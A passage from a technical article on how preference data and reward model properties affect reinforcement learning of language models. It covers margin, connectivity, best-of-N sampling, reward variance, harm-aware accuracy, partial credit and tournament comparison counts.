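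Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses, Choi and colleagues' advantages are the standardised ranks multiplied by 1.31, and their mean square is 1.71 times GRPO's. Choi and colleagues link this larger size to the policy moving away from its starting point faster. The experiment also didn't include a rule that used only the top few ranks, so we can't tell from it whether the order of the middle responses contributed to the gains.

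### Margin and connectivity

The argument about learning a consistent scale doesn't depend on the training rule. A reward model can infer the order of A and B without a direct comparison if other comparisons link them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties of a dataset that determine how well this works.

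The margin of a pair of responses is the difference between their target scores, which are the scores a reward model would learn from unlimited data. The model orders the pair correctly if its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself, so it can make a larger error on a pair with a wide margin and still get the order right.

Connectivity describes how well the compared pairs link the responses together. For two possible scoring functions, f and g, take their average squared disagreement about score differences in the training pairs and divide it by the same average for the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take:

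$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

Here Δf is the difference between the scores that f gives the two responses in a pair. When λ is close to zero, two scoring functions can agree on nearly all the training data and still differ on the test pairs.

Suppose annotators judge only the first-round pairs A–H, B–G, C–F and D–E, and each response has its own separate score. No comparison links one pair to another, so connectivity is zero. Adding ten points to both A and H doesn't change any difference in the training data, but it can reverse the order of A and B. In a real reward model, responses share features, which rules out many such changes. Comparisons across prompts would add links, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the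 same prompt.

With separate scores and a test on all 28 pairs, connectivity is 1 when annotators judge every pair equally often, 0.5 when they only compare A with each of the others, and 0.08 when they only compare neighbours, from A–B down to G–H. Comparing only neighbours does worst because annotators make mistakes, and the errors in the estimated differences accumulate over the seven links between A and H. When A is the common opponent, any two other responses are only two links apart, and the rate at which each loses to A shows how they compare, provided A sometimes loses. If G loses to A 90% of the time and H loses 95% of the time, G is probably better. If annotators made no mistakes, comparing neighbours would prove the whole order, while comparing each response with A would prove only that A is best.

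Pukdee and colleagues combine the two properties in a lower bound on ranking accuracy, which holds with high probability for any threshold k above zero:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(|\text{margin}|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k. The second is an upper bound on how many of those pairs the model might get wrong. D is a constant. C measures how hard the scoring function is to learn from the available data, so it shrinks as developers collect more comparisons. Low connectivity makes the second term larger.

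In a simulation with 16 items, spacing the target scores evenly without changing their order widened the narrowest margins, and a small neural network learned the order more accurately, especially from few comparisons. A second simulation varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard. Both extremes produced poorly connected data and low accuracy, although good connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

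They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses, and a stronger reward model labeled the better response in each pair.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
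| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the narrowest margins and the highest connectivity, and it beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both emphasise safety. UltraFeedback did best, but it also matched the test. The theory doesn't explain every difference. HH-RLHF had a slightly wider margin than PKU-SafeRLHF and almost four times the connectivity, but no better accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of subject matter.

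### What pairs built around the best response can teach

Many developers build their pairs by sampling N responses and having an annotator or another model pick the best. The rejected response is chosen at random from the others in best-versus-random data, and is the worst of them in best-versus-worst data. When N = 2, both methods produce ordinary pairs.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, proved that data from such methods can reveal the whole order, though neither method seems suited to learning it. If the sample contains A to H, the first method pairs A with one of the other seven and the second pairs A with H, so neither compares D with E. But if the next sample doesn't include A, B or C, D may be the best response, and either method would then pair it with another.

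Their proof starts with a simplified case in which the chosen and rejected responses come from separate samples. Let $p_+(y)$ be the probability that response y appears as the chosen one and $p_-(y)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. When y and y′ form a pair, the odds that y is the chosen one are

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, those odds equal $e^{r(y)-r(y')}$. With unlimited data, the reward model therefore learns the score $r(y)=\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$, plus a constant.

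Now let u be a response's percentile in the distribution from which the developers sample, written as a number between 0 and 1. If there are many possible responses and none is especially common, the best of N falls near u with $Nu^{N-1}$ times the probability of a single draw, and the worst with $N(1-u)^{N-1}$ times that probability. Leaving out constants, the learned rewards are

$$r_{\text{best vs single draw}}=(N-1)\log u,\qquad r_{\text{best vs worst}}=(N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

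Both increase with u, so both put all the responses in the correct order. A developer who wants a full ordering can therefore get it from pairs built around the best response, without comparing every response with every other, at least when data is unlimited.

In practice, both responses come from the same sample, so the better one always wins. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by pushing the scores further apart, limited only by the model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the result still approaches the simplified case as N grows. The remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random data and shrinks exponentially for best-versus-worst data. However, they average this gap over the pairs in the training data. With a large N, nearly all best-versus-worst pairs consist of a very good response and a very bad one, so a tiny average gap doesn't rule out mistakes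 on responses of middling quality.

### How many responses to sample

Increasing N widens every margin, but not equally. When N = 4 and the rejected response comes from a separate draw, the reward at the 20th percentile is 2.08 above the reward at the 10th, while the reward at the 90th is 0.35 above the reward at the 80th. Data built around the best response therefore gives the narrowest margins near the top. When the rejected response is the worst of four, both differences are 2.43, and the narrowest margins are in the middle.

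A larger N also changes which responses are paired. The table gives the shares of pairs in which both responses come from the top half of the distribution, both from the bottom half, or one from each.

| N | Best vs random: both top half | Best vs random: both bottom half | Best vs random: one from each | Best vs worst: one from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% | 58% | 88% |
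| 8 | 43% | 0.4% | 57% | 99% |
| 16 | 47% | 0.002% | 53% | 99.997% |

Both responses in a pair can come from the bottom half only if all N responses do, which quickly becomes very rare as N grows. Best-versus-random data still contains many comparisons within the top half, but best-versus-worst data loses those comparisons as well. For eight equally likely responses and a test on all pairs, connectivity is 1 at N = 2. As N grows, it falls towards 0.5 for best-versus-random data, because A becomes the common opponent, and towards zero for best-versus-worst data, because only the comparison between A and H remains.

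Pukdee and colleagues expected a large N to help when there are few training pairs and a small N to catch up when there are many. They tested this on 16 synthetic items, using the simplified version in which the rejected response is drawn separately. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

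They also ran a test with UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, using a strong reward model in place of the annotators. Best-versus-worst data did better than best-versus-random data when there were few pairs, and about equally well when there were many. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs. With more pairs, a small N did as well as a large one here, but never better. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less in this test because its pairs don't cover all responses evenly.

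In the best-versus-random version of that test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce. Finding the best of N responses in a knockout takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, which is four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds.

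The 2,048 pairs take 15 comparisons each, or 30,720 judgements in total, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs that gave the same accuracy. The recommendation makes sense if an annotator can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which Pukdee and colleagues think may be fairly easy with images. For long written answers that annotators must compare two at a time, ordinary pairs would have taken much less work. Part of the extra work is wasted because the method trains on one pair per sample and ignores the rest of the knockout's results.

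### Which responses to sample

Developers can also widen margins by changing the mix of responses they sample. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of two responses as the share of the distribution that lies between them in quality. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when their between mass is larger. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend sampling many responses that fall between the ones the reward model most needs to distinguish. For example, developers who want the model to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones should include plenty of mediocre answers in the sample.

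The same probability mass between two responses affects the margin between them more at the bottom of the distribution than at the top. When the rejected response is a separate draw, the margin grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the two percentiles, which is 0.69 for the 20th and 10th percentiles but 0.12 for the 90th and 80th. Best-versus-random data therefore needs a much larger N to separate two excellent responses as clearly as two poor ones.

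To test the principle, the researchers made responses from a chosen band of quality more or less common, then trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random pairs with N = 4. They used three tasks:

- On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety task, adding low-scoring responses helped most, and adding high-scoring ones did substantial harm.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing responses from the middle of the range helped, and adding high-scoring ones hurt.
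- On UltraFeedback, adding responses in several bands from the lower middle to the top of the range lowered accuracy, and removing them raised it.

The principle predicts the safety result. The mathematics result needs more explanation, because removing middling responses might seem to reduce the between mass. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the model they sampled from was already strong, and most of its responses scored about as high as the correct answers in the test. The wrong answers in the test scored much lower, so the model's middling responses probably did not fall between the two groups. The researchers describe the evidence from the score distributions on UltraFeedback as weaker.

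Adding more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three tasks, including mathematics, where the test was to tell a correct answer from the most convincing wrong one. This fits the earlier result that comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses produced a worse policy than comparisons between the policy's own responses. A reward model may need to be trained on comparisons between the best responses and weaker ones, even when the aim is to recognise the best.

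The between-mass principle isn't in itself a reason to prefer a full ordering. If the distinction that matters is between A and B, the principle implies sampling more responses of about their quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested only ranking accuracy on fixed sets of pairs, leaving open how the choice of pairs affects a policy trained with the resulting reward model.

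## The view that it depends on the policy being trained

This view considers the policy being trained, whereas the previous two judge a reward model only by its ranking. Reinforcement learning only uses the scores of responses that the policy produces, so the same reward model can improve one policy quickly and another hardly at all. Two studies from an overlapping team at Princeton develop this idea. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) showed that some scoring errors can speed up training.

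### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, every score is close to the average, so the advantages are close to zero and the policy barely changes. This can happen even when the model ranks the responses perfectly, because ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores.

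Razin and colleagues measure these gaps with the reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses, $y$ and $y'$, drawn independently from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a reward model ranks the eight responses A to H correctly, with scores falling from 0.7 to 0 in steps of 0.1. If a policy produces all eight equally often, the reward variance is 0.0525. If it produces only D and E, equally often, the variance is 0.0025, which is 21 times smaller. The reward model and its ranking accuracy are the same in both cases.

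Their main theorem sets a minimum on the time $t$ that training needs to raise the average reward by a chosen amount:

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. The theorem applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, with or without a KL penalty. The factor $c$ depends on several things, including the size of the desired improvement, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

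Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the first update small, but not that training will be slow, because later updates could grow rapidly. Razin and colleagues proved that they can't, since low variance also limits how quickly the updates change.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it probably wouldn't help. Developers estimate each update from a few sampled responses, and larger scores amplify the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling didn't change their results. GRPO's standardised scores and rules that use only ranks may also amplify noise, since both spread the advantages out even when the responses hardly differ.

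A second theorem compares two reward models for the same policy, which is simplified to have a separate adjustable parameter for each response. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and a very inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single good response far above the others and ranks the others in reverse order. With our eight responses, it might rank A first, then H, G and so on up to B. The policy would learn to produce A even though the reward model ordered only the seven pairs involving A correctly, a ranking accuracy of 25%.

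This extreme case supports the top-only view if the policy already produces A fairly often, since the time needed is inversely proportional to A's starting probability. A third theorem compares policies under two reward models, one that gives a high score only to A and one that does so only to B. A policy that often produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second, and the reverse is true for a policy that often produces B but almost never A. A developer therefore couldn't use a benchmark that ignores the policy to choose between the two reward models.

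None of this applies to best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring response however small its lead. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. They also consider accuracy desirable in reinforcement learning, because it usually protects somewhat against over-optimisation. Their theorems concern how fast the true reward rises early in training, before over-optimisation begins.

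### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues trained reward models on different sets of comparisons so that the models would differ in variance and accuracy. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Some comparisons were between its own responses, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labelled all the pairs and stood in for the true reward. The researchers also made an artificial reward model by narrowing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

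| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's own responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, narrowed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

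They then trained the policy with each reward model for six passes through the prompts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The perfectly accurate reward model with narrowed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, one of the proxies even did better than training on the true reward, but it later lost that lead. With enough training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

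After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The −0.28 depends heavily on the artificial reward model, which has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so it's unclear from their results which of the two mattered more.

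The first five rows may be more useful than the correlations for deciding which comparisons to collect. Compared with training only on UltraFeedback pairs, training only on the policy's own pairs doubled the variance, raised accuracy on the policy's responses by seven points, and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by 13 points. A mix with 75% of pairs from the policy kept nearly all of the gain and lost only three points on UltraFeedback. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which comparisons between a policy's own responses worked better than comparisons between Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

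A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in true reward.

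A more accurate reward also doesn't help much where it doesn't separate the responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that tracked the true accuracy of a changing policy's answers about twice as closely as the alternative reward did, measured over 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run. The improvement only partly carried over to the policy, because in some groups of responses both rewards gave almost no usable signal.

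### Which responses gain probability

Reward variance describes the policy's responses as a whole, whereas Shang and colleagues look at each response separately to work out which scoring errors matter. They analyse a single prompt and a simple policy in which each response has a fixed list of features. A response's logit is a weighted sum of its features, and training adjusts the weights. A higher logit means a higher probability relative to the other responses.

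If the responses have nothing in common (their feature vectors are perpendicular and of length one), the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,A(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $A(y)$ its advantage. A response that the policy produces often can therefore gain ground faster than a better one it rarely produces. Proposition 1 gives the general rule for responses that do share features. Every other response $z$ then contributes $\pi(z)A(z)$ times the similarity between $z$ and $y$, so a good response raises those that resemble it and lowers those that are its opposite.

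From this rule, Shang and colleagues derive five types of error:

| Scoring error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| The wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless the response is the best one |
| The response with the wrong score is very rare under the starting policy | Benign |
| A mediocre response, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy doesn't settle on it |
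| A poor response gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful: it can cause over-optimisation |
| A poor response, more common than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |

The first type is benign because the average proxy reward never falls in this idealised form of training. A response that scores below the starting average therefore stays below average, and its own negative advantage keeps lowering its probability. If G and H both score below average, training makes both rarer whichever one the reward model prefers. Swapping them can still make an early update slightly less efficient, as the calculation with ranks showed, but this effect fades as both disappear. The main exception is a low-scoring response that closely resembles high-scoring ones, since making those more likely can also raise its probability.

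Proposition 2 covers rare responses. Suppose the proxy reward is wrong only about a set of responses $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. Now train one copy of the policy on the proxy and another on the true reward. Up to time $T$, the probabilities that the two copies give to any set of responses differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that

$$\pi_0(Z)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of the set and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The authors prove this for exact updates, which take account of every response. The result therefore doesn't rest on the fact that a developer would seldom sample a rare response.

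The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With $B=1$, $\Delta=2$ and a tolerance of one percentage point, the responses in $Z$ must start with a probability of no more than about one in 2.2 million to satisfy the condition for one unit of training time. For two units, the limit is about one in 50 billion. Errors about more common responses may still be harmless in practice, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it. The proposition is therefore a weaker objection to the top-only view, in which rare but excellent responses matter most, than it might seem.

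### How a mediocre response can hold up training

The beneficial error is the surprising one. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest, treated as a single response for simplicity, have −1. The policy starts with the probabilities below, which give it an average reward of −0.818.

| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Advantage | Initial change in logit |
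|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.001 | 1 | 1.818 | 0.0018 |
| Mediocre | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.618 | 0.1618 |
| The rest | 0.899 | −1 | −0.182 | −0.1636 |

The best response has the larger advantage, but the mediocre one is 100 times as common, so the mediocre response's logit grows about 89 times as fast. After about 34 units of training time, the mediocre response makes up 99% of the policy's output.

The best response becomes slightly more common at first, because the poor ones are losing probability. Its probability then falls to about 0.000009, less than a hundredth of its starting value. The policy's average reward is now almost exactly 0.8. The best response still has an advantage of 0.2, but the policy produces it too rarely for the advantage to have much effect. The best response takes about 650,000 units of training time to make up half of the policy's output.

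Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. Only the best response has a positive advantage, so its probability rises from the start. It reaches one half after about 290 units, whereas training on the correct rewards takes more than 2,000 times as long to get there.

The starting reward variance would have been misleading here. It is 0.295 with the correct rewards and only 0.004 with the mistaken ones. But with the correct rewards, the variance falls below 0.00001 during training, when the best response is rarest, because nearly every response the policy produces then earns 0.8. Shang and colleagues observe the same about their theorem. The earlier result about low variance still holds, but a developer who checks the variance only at the start could miss a later collapse.

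Their Theorem 1 shows that the delay has no upper limit. For any given length of time, training on the true reward will take at least that much longer than training on a proxy that gives the mediocre response the lowest score, if the best response is rare enough at the start. If $p$ is the best response's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and no faster than $p^{-1}$ with the proxy.

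The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With these rewards, the poor responses would have to make up between 4% and 8% of the starting output and the best response less than about one in a million, with almost all the rest being the mediocre response. Stalls also happen in less extreme cases. In simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre response a starting probability of 50% and the best one 5%, 10% or 15%. The policy stalled on the mediocre response, for longer when the best one was rarer. The same happened when they estimated the updates from samples.

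### How far the theory reaches

Real responses share features, and this can reverse the result. If the best and mediocre responses have opposite features, making the mediocre one more likely always makes the best one less likely. The delay is then longer, and from some starting points the policy never does better than the mediocre response. If the two are alike, learning to produce the mediocre one can also make the best one more likely. In one such case, Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre response causes no comparable delay. When the similarity is strong enough, the error of giving the mediocre response a low score becomes harmful instead of beneficial, because it also holds back the best response and permanently stops the policy from reaching it.

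Two clear explanations of why the sky is blue, one with a better example, probably fall into the second group. Training on the weaker explanation should help the policy learn to write the better one. A polite answer that avoids the question is more likely to be a trap, because practice at avoiding questions doesn't teach a policy to explain. A developer would need to know which situation applies before deliberately lowering the scores of mediocre responses.

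The theory also assumes exact updates. In the example, a batch of 16 sampled responses would include the best one 1.6% of the time. In the other batches, the mistaken reward model would score every response −1, and the policy would learn nothing. With the correct rewards, the policy would still learn to prefer the mediocre response to the poor ones. The speed-up therefore depends on sampling the best response often enough to learn from it.

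Shang and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty, and that penalty can make the stall permanent. As derived for the top-only view, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With β = 0.1 and the correct rewards, the optimal policy in the example produces the mediocre response 93% of the time and the best one only 7%. With the mistaken rewards, it produces the best one almost every time, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is 6.9 instead of 2.4, which may be more than a developer wants.

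Finally, the analysis covers one prompt at a time. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one can change its responses to others. Shang and colleagues list these interactions among the questions for future work. They ran experiments with real language models to see whether their conclusions were useful despite the simplifications.

### Harm-aware accuracy

If some ranking errors do no harm, a test of reward models shouldn't count them. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ as correct if

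$$r(x,y_r)\;<\;\max\big\{r(x,y_c),\;\bar V(x)\big\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt, which the researchers estimated from ten samples. The new measure forgives a mistake when the rejected response scores below that average, since training is unlikely to make such a response more common.

If the same eight responses have evenly spaced scores and a policy produces them equally often, the average score falls between those of the fourth and fifth responses. The list A, B, C, D, H, G, F, E reverses the bottom four and has an ordinary accuracy of 79%, but a harm-aware accuracy of 100%. The list D, C, B, A, E, F, G, H reverses the top four and scores 79% on both measures. For this policy, harm-aware accuracy depends on accuracy in the top half of the ranking. For a policy that mostly produces A and B, the average would be higher and harm-aware accuracy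 would exclude more errors.

Harm-aware accuracy can also be too lenient. A reward model that ranks A last and the other seven responses in the right order has an ordinary accuracy of 75% and a harm-aware accuracy of 86%, although it would train the policy to avoid its best response. Errors about the best response are an exception in the theory, but the measure can't treat them as one because a pair of responses doesn't show whether the chosen one is excellent or merely the better of two poor ones.

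Shang and colleagues tested which measure better predicts the results of training. They used 13 reward models to train four small policies, two from the Llama family and one each from the OLMo and Qwen families. They ran RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts three times for each combination of reward model and policy, 156 runs in all, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They then checked how closely each measure's ranking of the reward models matched a ranking by how much each one raised the true reward.

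Harm-aware accuracy usually matched better than ordinary accuracy. A developer who picked the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would also usually have given up less of the available improvement than one who went by ordinary accuracy. The pattern held with a different dataset, with a different reward model as the true reward and with a GPT model as the judge. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these would be convincing alone, and the evidence for harm-aware accuracy is its fairly consistent lead over ordinary accuracy.

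The researchers also tried giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy was likely to produce, as their result about rare responses might suggest, but this didn't consistently help. Errors about improbable responses therefore don't seem to be the main reason ranking accuracy predicts training so poorly, at least for these policies and prompts.

The choice of test prompts mattered more. Shang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, instead of on prompts used in training. Of the 13 reward models, those that scored higher on this benchmark tended to raise true reward less. The researchers suggest that even the better measures fall short because rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward and because test sets often leave out the prompts and responses that matter in training.

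### When partial credit holds a policy back

A partly correct answer is an example of a mediocre response. Many tasks have several requirements that a program can check, and developers must decide whether to reward a response that meets only some of them. If only fully correct responses are useful, partial credit is the kind of scoring error that can make a policy stall.

Shang and colleagues tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They added the same two constraints from IFBench, a test of instruction following, to each of 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. One such constraint is that the response must start with a verb. They trained the policy with GRPO under two reward schemes. The first gave 0.5 for each constraint a response met, and the second gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

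When the policy started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When it started out about equally good at the two, both schemes tended to work well. Results were similar with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

However, all-or-nothing rewards were unreliable. In the setting where partial credit had failed, the policy learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. This is probably due to the lack of signal that Razin and colleagues describe. If no response in a group meets both constraints, every response gets 0, so the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. The researchers sampled 96 responses per prompt. If 1% of the policy's responses are fully correct, a group of 96 includes at least one 62% of the time. If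 only 0.1% are, that falls to 9%.

The starting probabilities didn't fully determine the result either. With some pairs of constraints, the policy quickly learned both under partial credit despite a large initial gap between them, and all-or-nothing rewards sometimes failed. Shang and colleagues also cite work on policies that almost never produce a fully correct response, where starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout. Partial credit can thus help a policy start succeeding sometimes, but limit its improvement after that.

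Other researchers have tried to keep the extra signal while avoiding the harm. *Beyond Binary* (2026) defends partial credit for computer programs that pass some of their tests. It agrees that a simple version can mislead training, and proposes a corrected reward that accounts for each test's difficulty, so a policy would gain less from passing only the easy ones.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) gives partial credit in long chains of reasoning, rewarding each segment for how far it advances along the steps of a reference solution. Used directly, such a reward can favour policies that are not the best at reaching the answer. The paper proposes giving a response full credit for earlier steps once it reaches a later one that makes them unnecessary. With this change, if some policy reaches the answer with probability one, the best policies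 are the same as under a reward for the final answer alone.

This keeps partial credit from changing the goal of training, but the policy could still stall before reaching it. In the example with the mediocre response, the policy stalled even though it was training on the true reward, which already had the right goal.

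## Whether finding the best takes fewer comparisons than ordering everyone

A developer who wants only the best responses should be able to save comparisons by leaving the others unordered. How many they save depends on how often annotators make mistakes and on how the developer chooses the pairs, for example by following a tournament format. In *An Analysis of Tournament Structure*, Pham and Iida (2016) consider the knockout the best format for picking a single winner. This supports part of a common belief that the knockout and the Swiss system both find the top entrants with few comparisons but put the rest in the wrong order. The belief is wrong mainly about the Swiss system.

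### Counting comparisons without noise

Suppose first that annotators never make mistakes. The table shows how many comparisons each task takes for the eight responses in the earlier example and for 64 responses.

| Task | 8 responses | 64 responses | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the best | 7 | 63 | n − 1 |
| Find the best and the second best | 9 | 68 | n + log₂ n − 2 |
| Order all of them (least that any method can guarantee) | 16 | 296 | log₂(n!), rounded up |
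| Compare every pair | 28 | 2,016 | n(n − 1)/2 |

Finding the best of 64 responses takes at least 63 comparisons, because each of the other 63 must lose at least once and a comparison produces only one loser. A knockout tournament achieves this minimum.

Finding the second best response takes only five more comparisons. It can have lost only to the best response, which beat six opponents in six rounds, so five comparisons among those six are enough to find it. An ordinary knockout skips this step and gives second place to the losing finalist. Lewis Carroll objected to this practice in an essay on tennis prizes, which Bibliomania reprints. He calculated that with 32 players, the second best has only a 16/31 chance of getting the second prize, which is the chance of starting in the opposite half of the draw from the best. The odds against the best four all getting their proper prizes are 12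 to 1.

There are 64! possible orders of 64 responses, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Finding the full order can therefore take 296 comparisons, however the developer chooses them. Merge sort, which sorts two halves separately and then merges them, never needs more than 321. Finding the full order thus takes almost five times as many comparisons as finding only the best response.

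A round-robin compares all 2,016 pairs, but most of those comparisons are redundant if there are no mistakes. The knockout's 63 comparisons settle the order of only 192 of those pairs, either directly or through a chain of wins.

### A knockout that allows for mistakes

When annotators make mistakes, the developer has to repeat comparisons or accept a higher risk of a wrong answer. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) relaxes the goal to finding an item that is nearly the best. This item must have at least a 1/2 − ε chance of beating the true best, and the method must find one with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05, an item that beats the best 45% of the time is good enough.

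The measure of efficiency here is the total number of comparisons, which Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) call the sample complexity in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. Every comparison counts equally, which suits preference data because judging two poor responses takes about as much effort as judging two good ones.

The algorithm is a knockout tournament with random pairings, in which each match compares two items repeatedly. A match ends when one item has a clear enough lead or when the number of comparisons reaches a limit. The limit rises each round because later rounds have fewer matches, so extra comparisons per match add less to the total.

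Suppose response A is in a knockout with seven others and beats each of them in 73% of comparisons. With one comparison per match, A wins the knockout 39% of the time. If the semi-finals are best of three and the final is best of five, A's chance rises to 52%, for at most 15 comparisons. Reversing the order, with best of five in the first round and a single comparison in the final, gives A the same chance but takes up to 27 comparisons.

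Falahatgar and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. In round $i$, they allow the best surviving item to fall short of the previous round's best by at most

$$\frac{c\,\epsilon}{2^{i/3}},\qquad c=2^{1/3}-1\approx 0.26$$

with a failure probability of at most $\delta/2^i$. Over all the rounds, these shortfalls add up to no more than ε and the failure probabilities to no more than δ. Meeting the tighter limit takes about 59% more comparisons per match in each round, plus a little extra for the higher confidence, but the number of matches halves. The total therefore stays within a fixed multiple of the first round's cost:

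$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The $O$ means that the number of comparisons is at most a constant times this expression. Falahatgar and colleagues infer from earlier work that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The constant in the bound matters in practice. For 64 items with ε = δ = 0.1, the limits on all the matches add up to about 680,000 comparisons. Matches between clearly different items would end much sooner, but no developer could plan a preference dataset around a limit that high. The bound is useful for estimating how the number of comparisons grows with n, but not for deciding how many to collect for a small group of responses.

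The guarantee also assumes that repeated comparisons of the same pair are independent. If mistakes come from the fixed biases of individual annotators, each repeat needs a new annotator, because asking the same person or model again may produce the same mistake.

### From one winner to a full order

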